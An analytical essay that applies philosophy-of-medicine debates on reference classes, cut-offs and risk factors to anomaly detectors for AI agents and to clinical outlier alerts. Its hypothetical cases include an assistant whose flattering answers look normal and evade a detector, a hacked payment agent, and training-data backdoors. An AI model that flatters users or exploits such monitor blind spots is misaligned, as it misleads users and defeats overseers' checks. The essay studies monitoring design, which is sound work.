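Wiśniewski (2012), in *A note on being healthy*, proposes a test for proper reference classes that uses only biological facts. The features that members of a class share must not reduce their prospects of survival or reproduction relative to the whole species. This excludes heavy drinkers and people with diabetes. Kingma (2012), in a reply with the same title, points out that men die younger than women in nearly all societies, so the test would exclude men too. If only a large reduction counted, the test would admit people with the common cold.

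Wiśniewski defended using age groups for comparison by arguing that the mere passage of time does not weaken anyone. Kingma answers that glucose in the urine does not weaken anyone either, since the underlying diabetes does the damage. "People with glucose in their urine" would therefore pass the test while "people with diabetes" would fail it, so the result would depend on how we describe the group.

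Boorse replied in 2014 with an analogy, which Werkhoven (2020) sets out and criticizes in *Health and Reference Classes*. One theory defines a mare as an adult female horse and another as an adult female mammal. We must choose between them to decide whether a sow is a mare, but the choice involves no values, because the second theory gets the word wrong. Werkhoven objects that anyone who knows English knows what a mare is, whereas nobody can tell from the meaning of "disease" whether short-sightedness is one. Boorse could appeal to how doctors use the word "disease", but Kingma could then say that their usage reflects their values.

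Werkhoven's own replies are better. He argues that Kingma's charge of circularity rests on confusing what a definition means with how we justify it. Boorse may test his reference classes on clear cases of disease, just as a philosopher may test a theory of causation on clear cases of cause and effect, as long as the finished definition doesn't mention disease. The clear cases also don't simply follow people's preferences, as Boorse showed with the drafted man's flat feet.

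He adds a rule that a condition whose status is in dispute cannot define the comparison group. Whether short-sightedness is a disease depends on how short-sighted people's eyes compare with other people's, so comparing them only with one another would not answer the question. This seems a good rule, and it excludes Kingma's rival theory. Werkhoven thinks it does not exclude Boorse's own divisions, because it makes little sense to ask whether being male is healthy, though he admits that the question makes more sense for age.

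Under the World Health Organization's 1994 definition, a person has osteoporosis if their bone mineral density is at least 2.5 standard deviations below the average for young adults (Binney 2022, *Osteoporosis and risk of fracture*). Doctors therefore compare older women with young women, although bone density normally falls with age. Boorse's theory forbids this reference class, yet doctors use it, despite his claim that rival concepts of disease exist "only in the minds of philosophers".

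Boorse knew about this example and suggested that old age may not be a proper stage of human life, so young adults could be the right comparison for everyone. He saw that this comparison would make menopause pathological, which medicine doesn't seem ready to accept. According to Binney, some doctors worried about what is natural in old age, but the medical literature gives more weight to fractures. Many old people have a high risk of breaking a bone, so comparing them with one another would make a dangerous level of bone density look normal.

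### One message and four reference sets

*Justificatory explanations in machine learning* applies Kingma's argument to snoring and suggests that no empirical fact makes young adults an appropriate reference class for "normal" snoring and people with obesity an inappropriate one. Builders of anomaly detectors have even more freedom in choosing a reference class, since AI systems aren't already grouped by species, sex and age.

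Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents that pay its suppliers' invoices. One invoice arrives with new bank details, and an agent writes, "I have not paid this invoice because the bank details have changed. Please confirm them by phone." A detector sorts messages into kinds and flags any kind that makes up less than 1% of its reference set. The table gives invented figures for four reference sets. (Pretraining text is the huge collection of documents from which a language model first learns.)

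| Reference set | Share of messages that hold a payment for confirmation | Result | What the result tells the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pretraining text** | 0.001% | Flag | People rarely write messages like this |
| **Replies that reviewers approved** | 4% | Pass | Reviewers have accepted messages like this |
| **Previous version of the model** | 0.3% | Flag | The new version does this more than the old one, or the invoices have changed |
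| **Other agents running today** | 12% | Pass | This agent is not out of step with the others |

All four results are correct. Today's share is high because a fraudster has sent the company many forged invoices, while the previous version usually paid without checking. If the company's rule is to hold such payments, the agent did the right thing, even though two of the four comparisons flag its reply. Only one comparison would flag the wrong reply, "Invoice paid", which is rare in pretraining text but makes up most of the messages in the other three sets.

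Werkhoven's rule would stop the company from comparing held payments only with other held payments, but it allows all four sets in the table, so the company has to choose among them by what it wants to know. The previous version is the natural comparison for checking an update, and the other agents are the natural one for finding a single hacked agent. The approved replies come closest to showing whether the agent did its job, because the reviewers have already applied the company's standard to them. The trusted sets in experiments on mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) also get their authority from a standard that someone has already applied.

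### How the description changes what is rare

A detector that records only the kind of message would miss the wrong payment when comparing it with the approved replies. If it also recorded whether the bank details had changed, it would flag the reply, because the approved set contains no payments after a change of details. The same detector might still pass the reply if the reference set came from the previous version of the model, which could have made such payments regularly. For example, if details changed on 2% of invoices and the previous version held 0.3%, it paid the other 1.7% after a change.

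More features are not a complete remedy, because rarity can depend on the description even when there is only one thing to measure. Suppose that darts land evenly over a round board with a radius of 1, and let x be a dart's distance from the centre. The density of x, which is the probability per unit of distance, is

p(x) = 2x, for x between 0 and 1

Small values are rare, and only 1% of darts land within 0.1 of the centre. We could instead record y = x², which is the share of the board that lies closer to the centre than the dart. The density of y is

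p(y) = p(x) / (dy/dx) = 2x / 2x = 1

Every value of y is equally common. A detector that flags low densities would pick out the darts near the centre if its builders recorded x, but would not single out any darts if they recorded y. Both descriptions are correct, and each can be calculated from the other.

The Mahalanobis distance changes as well. With x, the average is 2/3 and the variance is 1/18, so the squared distance is 6.8 for a dart at 0.05 and 2.0 for a dart on the rim. With y, it is about 3.0 for both. If the cut-off for the squared distance is 4, the detector flags the dart at 0.05 when it uses x and neither dart when it uses y.

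The builders could avoid this by flagging the lowest 1% of values, since the same darts have the lowest x and the lowest y. But then they must decide that low values are the suspicious ones, and they can't infer that from the frequencies. With thousands of features, there is also no single order from low to high.

### Likelihoods that favour unfamiliar images

Density can mislead in practice, as it does with some generative models. A generative model learns a density from its training images and can then calculate how likely a new image is. An obvious way to detect unfamiliar images is to flag those with a low likelihood. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (Zhang and Wischik, 2022) discusses a well-known failure of this method. Nalisnick and colleagues trained a model on the photographs in CIFAR-10 and found that it gave higher likelihoods to SVHN, a set of pictures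 of house numbers, than to new photographs from CIFAR-10.

Zhang and Wischik argue that this is what basic probability should lead us to expect. Suppose the training data follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and the model has learned it perfectly. If new data have the same average and a variance of s², the average logarithm of their likelihood is

−½ log 2π − ½ s²

The average log-density is about −1.42 for more data like the training data. It is higher, about −0.92, for unfamiliar data with a standard deviation of only 0.1, because those data all lie near the middle, where the density is greatest. Nalisnick and colleagues gave a similar explanation for their result, that the house numbers have roughly the same average as the photographs and a smaller variance.

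The effect is stronger when there are many features. A picture in CIFAR-10 consists of 3,072 numbers. If each were independent and followed the same bell curve, nearly every picture would have a squared distance from the average between 2,800 and 3,350. A picture in which every number was exactly average would have a distance of 0 and the highest density, so a detector based on either measure would rate it as the most normal possible, although no picture in the set would look anything like it.

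Zhang and Wischik still think that low density is a reasonable test for outliers. Their objection is to using it to decide whether a case came from some other source. For that purpose, they recommend the likelihood ratio, which compares two densities:

LR(x) = p_out(x) / p_in(x)

Here p_in is the density of the familiar data and p_out is the density of the other source. By a standard theorem, no other test detects more cases from the other source at the same rate of false alarms.

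The ratio also removes the problem with the darts. Suppose a second player aims at the centre, so that the distances of their darts from it are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A dart at 0.05 has a density of 1 for this player and 0.1 for the first, so the ratio is 10. If we record y instead, the densities become 10 and 1, and the ratio is still 10. Changing the description multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels.

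The builders of a detector rarely know p_out. Zhang and Wischik show that many existing methods amount to likelihood ratios that substitute something else for p_out, such as a large collection of miscellaneous images or a distribution based on how far a program can compress a picture. Plain density is the special case in which the substitute is constant. But a density that is constant in x is not constant in x², so anyone who uses plain density makes an assumption about p_out by choosing how to describe the data.

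A likelihood ratio therefore makes the choice of a second dataset explicit. It shows objectively which dataset a case resembles more. This is relevant to malfunction only if the second dataset consists of malfunctions, such as payments to fraudsters, and somebody must have used a standard to identify those malfunctions.

### How far from usual is too far?

Even when everyone agrees on the comparison group and the features, someone has to choose a cut-off. Schwartz calls this the line-drawing problem for dysfunction. Schramme (2021), in *The Quantitative Problem for Theories of Dysfunction and Disease*, prefers "quantitative problem", because it arises only for functions that come in degrees. A heart that pumps no blood is failing on any account, but hearts that pump some blood range continuously from excellent to hopeless. Boorse called the lower limit of normal function arbitrary. Schwartz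 points out that he can't have meant it could lie anywhere, since a child taller than 60% of other children does not have dwarfism just because the parents wanted a taller one.

Natural selection does not supply a cut-off between health and disease either. Schwartz imagines five inherited variants whose bearers can expect 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2 and 5 offspring. Selection favours each variant over those with fewer expected offspring, so it ranks the five but does not determine where disease begins.

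Thorell (2021) argues in *Pathology as Reduced Efficiency* that Hausman's definition of efficiency has the same limitation. We can use it to determine which of two hearts is more efficient but not by how much, so the only general cut-off we can set is a percentile, such as the lowest 2.5%. Thorell proposes measuring a part by how long a standard organism could expect to live with a part that functioned the same way. This would show the size of a shortfall, though presumably someone would still have to decide how many lost years are too many.

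A percentile cut-off fixes in advance the share of people who count as ill, so the five worst walkers still counted as diseased after surgeons had repaired every damaged hip. Schwartz raises the same problem for the hearts of 20-year-old men. A rule that classifies the lowest 1% or 2% as dysfunctional would do so even if none of these men had heart failure.

In osteoporosis, the effect of the cut-off depends on the comparison group. The disease is defined as bone density more than 2.5 standard deviations below the average for young adults, whatever the patient's age. In a bell curve, about 0.6% of cases lie that far below the average. If doctors compared each age group with itself, about 0.6% of women would be diagnosed at 30 and at 80, however fragile the older women's bones were. Comparing everyone with young adults lets the share vary with the state of people's bones. By this definition,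 Binney reports, 22 million women and 5.5 million men in the European Union had osteoporosis in 2010.

A detector that flags 1% of its reference set behaves like the percentile rule. Suppose a company records 10,000 agent sessions in January and sets the limit at 40 tool calls because 100 sessions exceed that number. The engineers then fix a fault that made agents repeat themselves, and in June only five sessions out of 10,000 exceed 40 calls. The detector flags those five if the company keeps the January limit, but if the company recalculates the limit from June's sessions, it might fall to 22 calls, and the detector would flag 100 sessions again. A manager who counted the flags after each recalculation would see no change, whether the agents had improved or got worse.

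If the company keeps the January limit, the number of flags can change with the agents' behavior, as the fixed comparison with young adults allows for bones. But the company chose 40 calls only because 1% of sessions exceeded it, so the forty-first call need not mark any important change in a session.

Schramme thinks facts can provide a better cut-off. In his view, a part works normally if it produces the effect that the rest of the organism needs from it, and statistics are only a way of finding out what that effect is. A resting adult's heart has to pump about five litres a minute to keep the other organs working, and this would be true regardless of how many hearts could do it. Schramme concedes that we must first decide which state matters, since running requires more than resting, but after that the cut-off is a matter of fact.

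The company could set its limit in the same way. If its server fails when a session makes more than 60 calls, 60 is the right limit for protecting the server, whether 1% or half of sessions exceed it. Someone who wanted to control costs might need a lower limit.

### Purposes and values

Kingma argues that values enter when we justify a way of measuring dysfunction, even if the measurements themselves are value-free. *Wherein is the concept of disease normative?* describes her later distinction between these two levels. The same reasoning extends to the choice of features and cut-offs. *What is pregnancy and what is disease?* reports a similar argument by the philosopher Kukla that researchers make an evaluative judgement when they set the threshold for statistical significance beforehand.

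Boorse's general answer to arguments of this kind, which Kingma quotes, is that choosing to build a house of wood instead of concrete is an evaluative choice, but that doesn't make the concept of wood evaluative. Kingma accepts the point and allows him the more modest claim that once the reference classes are fixed, the facts determine who is ill. Likewise, once a detector's reference set, features, scoring rule and cut-off are fixed, whether a case is abnormal is an objective fact.

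Once we have a purpose, facts can also help us make these choices. If doctors want to predict fractures, they can test whether comparing old people's bone density with young people's works better than comparing it with that of others their age. Bone density alone is a rather poor guide, since many people with fairly normal density break bones, so doctors have developed tools that add other risk factors. They could discover all this without agreeing on what is natural in old age.

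The purpose itself needs a different kind of justification. Doctors also compare older men with young women, which disregards sex as well as age. Binney traces this to an ethical intuition that people with the same risk of fracture should receive the same diagnosis. Studies can show which men and women have the same risk, but they can't show that those people should receive the same diagnosis.

Not every choice the facts leave open expresses a value. *Health as a Secondary Property* agrees with Kingma that Boorse has no objective reason to prefer age and sex to post code or make of car, yet denies that disease is a value-laden concept. Someone who records a dart's distance instead of the square of that distance may do so just because distance is easier to measure. Kingma's argument does establish that the frequencies don't determine the choices, and that alone is a problem for the definition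 claim. If malfunction consisted in being abnormal by the choices that suit a given purpose, a change of purpose could change the verdict, so the purpose would be serving as a standard.

The company with the forged invoices could test its four reference sets on 200 past payments to fraudsters and 200 proper ones, and choose the set, features and cut-off that separate them best. It would know which payments were fraudulent because suppliers had complained that their money never arrived. The approved replies, with a record of changed bank details as a feature, would probably separate the payments best.

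## How much a flag tells us about malfunction

Suppose the company runs this test, and its detector flags 180 of the 200 payments to fraudsters and 2 of the 200 proper ones. About 99% of the flagged payments are fraudulent, but only because the company included equal numbers of both kinds. If fraudsters receive one payment in 1,000 in ordinary business, only about 8% of the payments flagged there will be fraudulent.

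A flag is still strong evidence of fraud, because it raises the probability from 0.1% to 8%. A flag counts as evidence if it raises the probability at all. Some detectors' flags do not raise it, but they look just as useful to anyone who counts only how many flagged cases are bad.

### When a flag makes malfunction more probable

Let b be the base rate, r the share of bad cases that the detector flags, and a the share of good cases that it flags. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a flagged case is bad is

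P(bad | flag) = rb / (rb + a(1 − b))

The flag raises the probability of malfunction if this is greater than b. Dividing both sides by b and multiplying by the denominator gives

r > rb + a(1 − b)

Subtracting rb from both sides leaves r(1 − b) > a(1 − b), or simply r > a. As long as some cases are good and some are bad, a flag is evidence of malfunction exactly when the detector flags bad cases more often than good ones. The base rate makes no difference to this condition, but it does affect how probable malfunction is after a flag. This is easier to see with odds:

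P(bad | flag) / P(good | flag) = (r / a) × b / (1 − b)

The likelihood ratio r/a measures the strength of the evidence. For the payments it is 0.9/0.01, or 90, so a flag makes the odds of fraud 90 times as high. But the odds were only 1 to 999 before the flag, so they rise to just 90 to 999. Fraud would be more likely than not after a flag only if more than one payment in 91 were fraudulent. The value of a is also uncertain, because a detector that flags 2% of proper payments could easily flag only 2 out of 200 in a test. If the true rate were 2%, only about 4% of flags would be correct.

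Now suppose another company has an assistant that comments on users' plans, and 30% of its answers flatter the user, by a standard the developers have set. The detector uses the assistant's own traffic as its reference set. Flattering answers resemble one another and look normal, while an answer that explains what is wrong with a particular plan is more likely to contain something unusual. The detector flags 1% of the flattering answers and 5% of the good ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.2, so a flag is evidence that the answer is good.

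| Per 100,000 cases | Payments | Assistant's answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Bad cases** | 100 | 30,000 |
| **Bad cases flagged** | 90 | 300 |
| **Good cases flagged** | 999 | 3,500 |
| **Share of flagged cases that are bad** | 8.3% | 7.9% |
| **Share of unflagged cases that are bad** | 0.01% | 30.9% |

Reviewers who looked only at flagged cases would find that about 8% were bad at each company. To learn whether the flags are evidence of malfunction, they also have to look at unflagged cases. In a random sample of 200 unflagged cases from each company, they would probably find no fraudulent payments but about 62 flattering answers. Random samples are less helpful for measuring how much fraud the detector misses, since reviewers would have to check about 10,000 unflagged payments to find one that was fraudulent. The company needs another source of information for that, such as suppliers' complaints.

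A detector is most likely to flag bad cases more often than good ones when the fault is rare in the reference set and good cases are similar, as properly paid invoices are. It is least likely to do so when the fault is habitual and good behaviour takes many forms. Builders can influence how often the detector flags good and bad cases by choosing the reference set and features. The base rate of bad cases depends on the deployment and can change quickly, for example when a fraudster sends many forged invoices.

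### Unusual treatment decisions

Researchers in Pittsburgh have been testing a version of the evidence claim on doctors' decisions since about 2007. Their main hypothesis, stated in the University of Pittsburgh's *Outlier-based clinical monitoring and alerting*, is that statistical outliers in treatment "correspond to medical errors often enough to justify the alerting". They compare each decision with decisions about similar patients, because an ordinary anomaly detector would mostly flag people with rare diseases.

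In an early study, *Conditional anomaly detection methods for patient-management alert systems*, Valko, Cooper and colleagues (2008) tested a detector on hospital records involving a dangerous reaction to the blood thinner heparin, which doctors confirm with an antibody test. Doctors had ordered the antibody test in 274 of 34,589 situations (0.79%). To create known anomalies, the researchers reversed the recorded decisions, so that an ordered test counted as one left out. The table compares their detector with the hospital's existing rule, and its last two columns are calculated from the paper's counts.

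| | True alarms | False alarms | Precision | Recall | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Existing rule** | 136 | 1,752 | 7.2% | 50% | 10 |
| **Anomaly detector** | 84 | 453 | 15.6% | 31% | 23 |

Even with a likelihood ratio of 23, about five out of six alarms were false. The detector raised far fewer false alarms than the rule but also found fewer of the cases. The evaluation measured how well the detector predicted doctors' decisions and assumed those decisions were right, so some of the "false" alarms may have concerned patients who should have had the test and didn't.

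Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues (2013), in *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting*, therefore asked physicians to judge the alerts. They trained models on the records of 2,878 heart surgery patients to estimate how probable each decision was, given the patient's condition. The anomaly score was

score = 1 − P(decision | patient's condition)

The system raised an alert only if a doctor's decision looked unusual given both the patient's condition beforehand and their condition a day later. Hauskrecht and colleagues selected 222 alerts from the records of another 1,608 patients. The alerts concerned laboratory tests that doctors had not ordered, drugs they had not given and drugs they had unexpectedly continued. Fifteen physicians reviewed the alerts in groups of three, and an alert counted as useful if at least two of the three thought it was.

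By this standard, 121 of the alerts (55%) were useful. The share was 66% for missing tests, 49% for continued drugs and 40% for missing drugs. In one useful alert, nobody had renewed a patient's one-week order for a thyroid hormone when the hospital stay ran longer than planned. In another case, the detector recommended heparin because patients usually receive it two days after heart surgery. This patient was back in surgery with persistent bleeding, so withholding the blood thinner was unusual but evidently right. The bleeding was recorded only in the written progress notes, which the detector did not use.

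The physicians judged only flagged decisions, so their verdicts give the precision of the alerts but not the likelihood ratio. The evidence claim is probably true here, since it seems unlikely that half of all ordinary decisions would deserve an alert. Comparing the alerts with one another gives better support. Physicians found 25% of the lowest-scoring alerts useful and 66% of the highest-scoring ones, so the odds that an alert was useful were about six times as high for the most unusual decisions. Still, the score separated useful from useless alerts with an AUROC of only 0.64.

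The standard was also rather uncertain, since two physicians in the same group gave the same verdict on between 59% and 80% of the alerts, depending on the pair. And calling an alert "useful" is a weaker verdict than calling the doctor's decision an "error", because a doctor may welcome a reminder about a defensible decision. Visweswaran, Mezger and colleagues acknowledge in *Identifying deviations from usual medical care using a statistical approach* (2010) that unusual treatment "may be intended and justified".

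A later report, *Data-driven identification of unusual clinical actions in the ICU* by Hauskrecht, Visweswaran and colleagues, extended the work to 24,658 stays in intensive care. Sixteen physicians evaluated 400 alerts and judged 52% of them correct. The figure was 66% for alerts about missing tests and 44% for alerts about missing drugs. The alerts came only from models that had predicted doctors' decisions well, about a fifth of the 1,297 that the researchers built. So for most kinds of decision, we don't know how often an outlier would have been a mistake.

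In *Screening for medication errors using an outlier detection system*, Schiff, Volk and colleagues (2017) tested a similar system, a commercial product called MedAware, on five years of records for 747,985 patients. According to a summary on PSNet, a patient-safety website, they reviewed 300 charts from the 15,693 resulting alerts, and about 75% of these alerts identified possible medication errors. *Better medicine through machine learning*, an editorial, reports that three-quarters of the alerts were valid according to the charts and that 75% of the valid ones were clinically useful. About 56% were therefore useful overall, which is close to the Pittsburgh figures, although this may be partly luck because the studies selected their alerts differently.

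Hogue, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of pharmacist evaluation of medication orders with predictions*, had 25 pharmacists rate 12,471 drug orders as typical or atypical. Their model's predictions matched the pharmacists' judgments poorly for single orders but satisfactorily for patients' whole drug profiles. The study tested whether a detector finds the orders that experts consider unusual, not whether those orders were mistakes.

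None of these reviews could show whether alerts improve treatment, since doctors might have corrected many of the errors anyway. A randomized trial that began in Pittsburgh's intensive care units in June 2025 addresses this question. According to Syfrah (2025), a website that lists clinical trials, the researchers compare how often doctors act after alerts that are revealed to them and after alerts that are withheld. The researchers review about 30 alerts per unit each day and reveal about five.

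### Risk factors and diseases

A flag that raises the probability of malfunction resembles a risk factor. In *Boundaries of Disease*, Boorse (2023) argues that medicine has begun to confuse risk factors with diseases. For example, doctors diagnose hypertension when systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two readings) is at least 140. They chose such limits largely because higher pressure makes strokes and heart disease more likely and drugs can lower it safely. Boorse accepts that this may be an excellent reason to treat it, but he denies that being at risk of a disease is itself a disease.

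He says a measurement can define a disease, serve as a criterion for diagnosing one, or merely justify treatment. For instance, a certain number of bacteria in a urine sample is a criterion for diagnosing a urinary tract infection but doesn't define the infection.

An anomaly score defines malfunction only if the definition claim is true. It could serve as a diagnostic criterion if nearly all flagged cases were bad, but the flags on payments fall far short of that. They justify checking a payment, so their role is closer to Boorse's third. A flagged payment that turns out to be proper was never slightly fraudulent, just as someone with high blood pressure who never has a stroke has not had a mild stroke.

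The comparison is imperfect because high blood pressure mostly indicates a risk of later disease, whereas the flagged payment is already either fraudulent or not. In that respect, a flag is more like a positive screening result.

A typical condition can also be risky. Boorse discusses Schwartz's example of a 60-year-old woman with a blood pressure of 150/80, which is near the median for women her age. A detector that compared her with other women her age would not flag her, although her blood pressure puts her at higher risk of heart disease than a lower one would. The assistant's flattering answers are a similar case, because its ordinary-looking answers are more likely to be bad than its unusual ones.

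A risk factor may cause a disease or only accompany it. Boorse cites Eric Oliver, a sceptic about the dangers of obesity, who holds that diet and lack of exercise cause both obesity and the illnesses people blame on it. On this view, blaming obesity is like blaming yellow teeth for a smoker's lung cancer. An anomaly score may well accompany a fault in the same way, without causing it. If developers trained a model until its behaviour no longer raised flags, they might remove the sign without fixing the fault.

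Lowering the limit for a risk factor means diagnosing people who are closer to normal. When experts lowered the limit for systolic blood pressure from 160 to 140, the number of Americans with a diagnosis rose by 35%. Overdiagnosis occurs when most of the newly diagnosed people suffer harm without benefit, and Boorse considers it a serious problem for at least some diseases. The operators of a detector face a similar choice when they set its cut-off. In the heart surgery study, a lower cut-off would have added alerts like those that physicians found useful only a quarter of the time.

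### Blocking, reviewing and discarding

How probable malfunction must be before people act on a flag depends on what they intend to do. Let p be the probability that a flagged case is bad, M the cost of letting a bad case through, and F the cost of stopping a good one. Stopping the flagged cases is worthwhile if

pM > (1 − p)F

For the payments, M must therefore be more than about 11 times F. If a fraudulent payment costs the company $5,000 and holding a proper one costs $20 in late fees, the company should hold every flagged payment, even though most of them are proper.

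For the assistant, M would have to be about 12 times F to justify blocking the flagged answers. But if a flattering answer did that much harm, the company would have an even stronger reason to block the unflagged answers, since 31% of those are flattering. No values of M and F could justify blocking only the flagged answers, unless the flagged flattering answers were much more harmful than the unflagged ones.

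| Use of the flag | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss |
|---|---|---|
| **Blocking** | Someone loses a good result or has to wait for it | The bad result takes effect |
| **Review** | A reviewer's time, and perhaps less attention to later flags | The fault continues until somebody notices it in another way |
| **Discarding training data** | The model loses a good example, usually without anyone knowing | The model learns from a bad example and may repeat the fault many times |

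In every use, a miss costs more if people have given up other checks because they trust the detector.

*The evidence for the effectiveness of safety alerts*, a review of pharmacy alert systems, describes a practical problem with blocking. In four studies, an alert prevented the prescription label from printing until a pharmacist intervened. One of these studies ended early because of false alarms, some of which identified patients as pregnant when they were not. A pharmacist could still release the drug to those patients, but if the Pittsburgh detector had carried out its recommendations automatically, it would have given heparin to the bleeding patient.

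Reviewing flags makes false alarms less harmful, so the cut-off can be lower. The payment company's reviewers would find one fraudulent payment for every 12 flags they checked, compared with one in 1,000 payments chosen at random. The assistant's reviewers would find flattery in about one in three answers chosen at random but only one in 13 flagged answers, so they would do better to ignore the flags.

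Missed cases and false alarms differ even more in the harm they do in screening before birth. Sonographers can miss hypoplastic left heart syndrome, a severe defect, in 30% to 40% of scans, and early detection lets a hospital prepare to treat the baby right after birth. In *Learning normal appearance for fetal anomaly screening*, Chotzoglou, Day and colleagues (2020) trained a detector only on healthy hearts and reached an average AUROC of 0.81. They intend its flags to prompt further investigation. At that accuracy, and with so rare a condition, most flags would probably be false alarms, but another scan does little harm compared with a missed defect.

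However, false alarms can lead to misses. In the studies that Hauskrecht and colleagues cite, doctors dismissed between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts, and doctors who dismiss most alerts may dismiss important ones too. Sheba Medical Center in Israel tried to reduce this problem with a system called MedAware. According to *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm*, MedAware raised almost 100 times fewer alerts than the hospital's older rules, and its alerts were five times more clinically relevant. If that means that five times the share of alerts was relevant, the older rules still raised about 20 times as many relevant alerts. Fewer alerts are better only if doctors would have overlooked most of the additional relevant ones. That may be true, since MedAware also led to over eight times as many changes to prescriptions, according to the same article.

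Mistakes are hardest to correct when a detector is used to discard training data, because usually nobody looks at what it removes. If developers used the payment detector to filter 100,000 training examples, they would remove 90 of the 100 bad ones and only 1% of the good ones. Losing the good examples is harmless if they closely resemble others that remain. But a detector selects unusual examples, so the good ones it removes are more likely than a random 1% to be the only examples of some skill, such as a rare solution to a hard problem. The ten bad examples that remain may have little effect, or a large one if an attacker designed them. Some of the backdoors in Lyons Keenan and colleagues' tests came from altering only 0.1% of the training images.

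Filtering the assistant's answers in the same way would remove 3,500 good answers and 300 flattering ones, raising the share of flattering answers in the training data from 30% to 30.9%. If the developers trained the next assistant on the remaining answers and used its traffic as the new reference set, frank answers could become rarer and so even more likely to be flagged.
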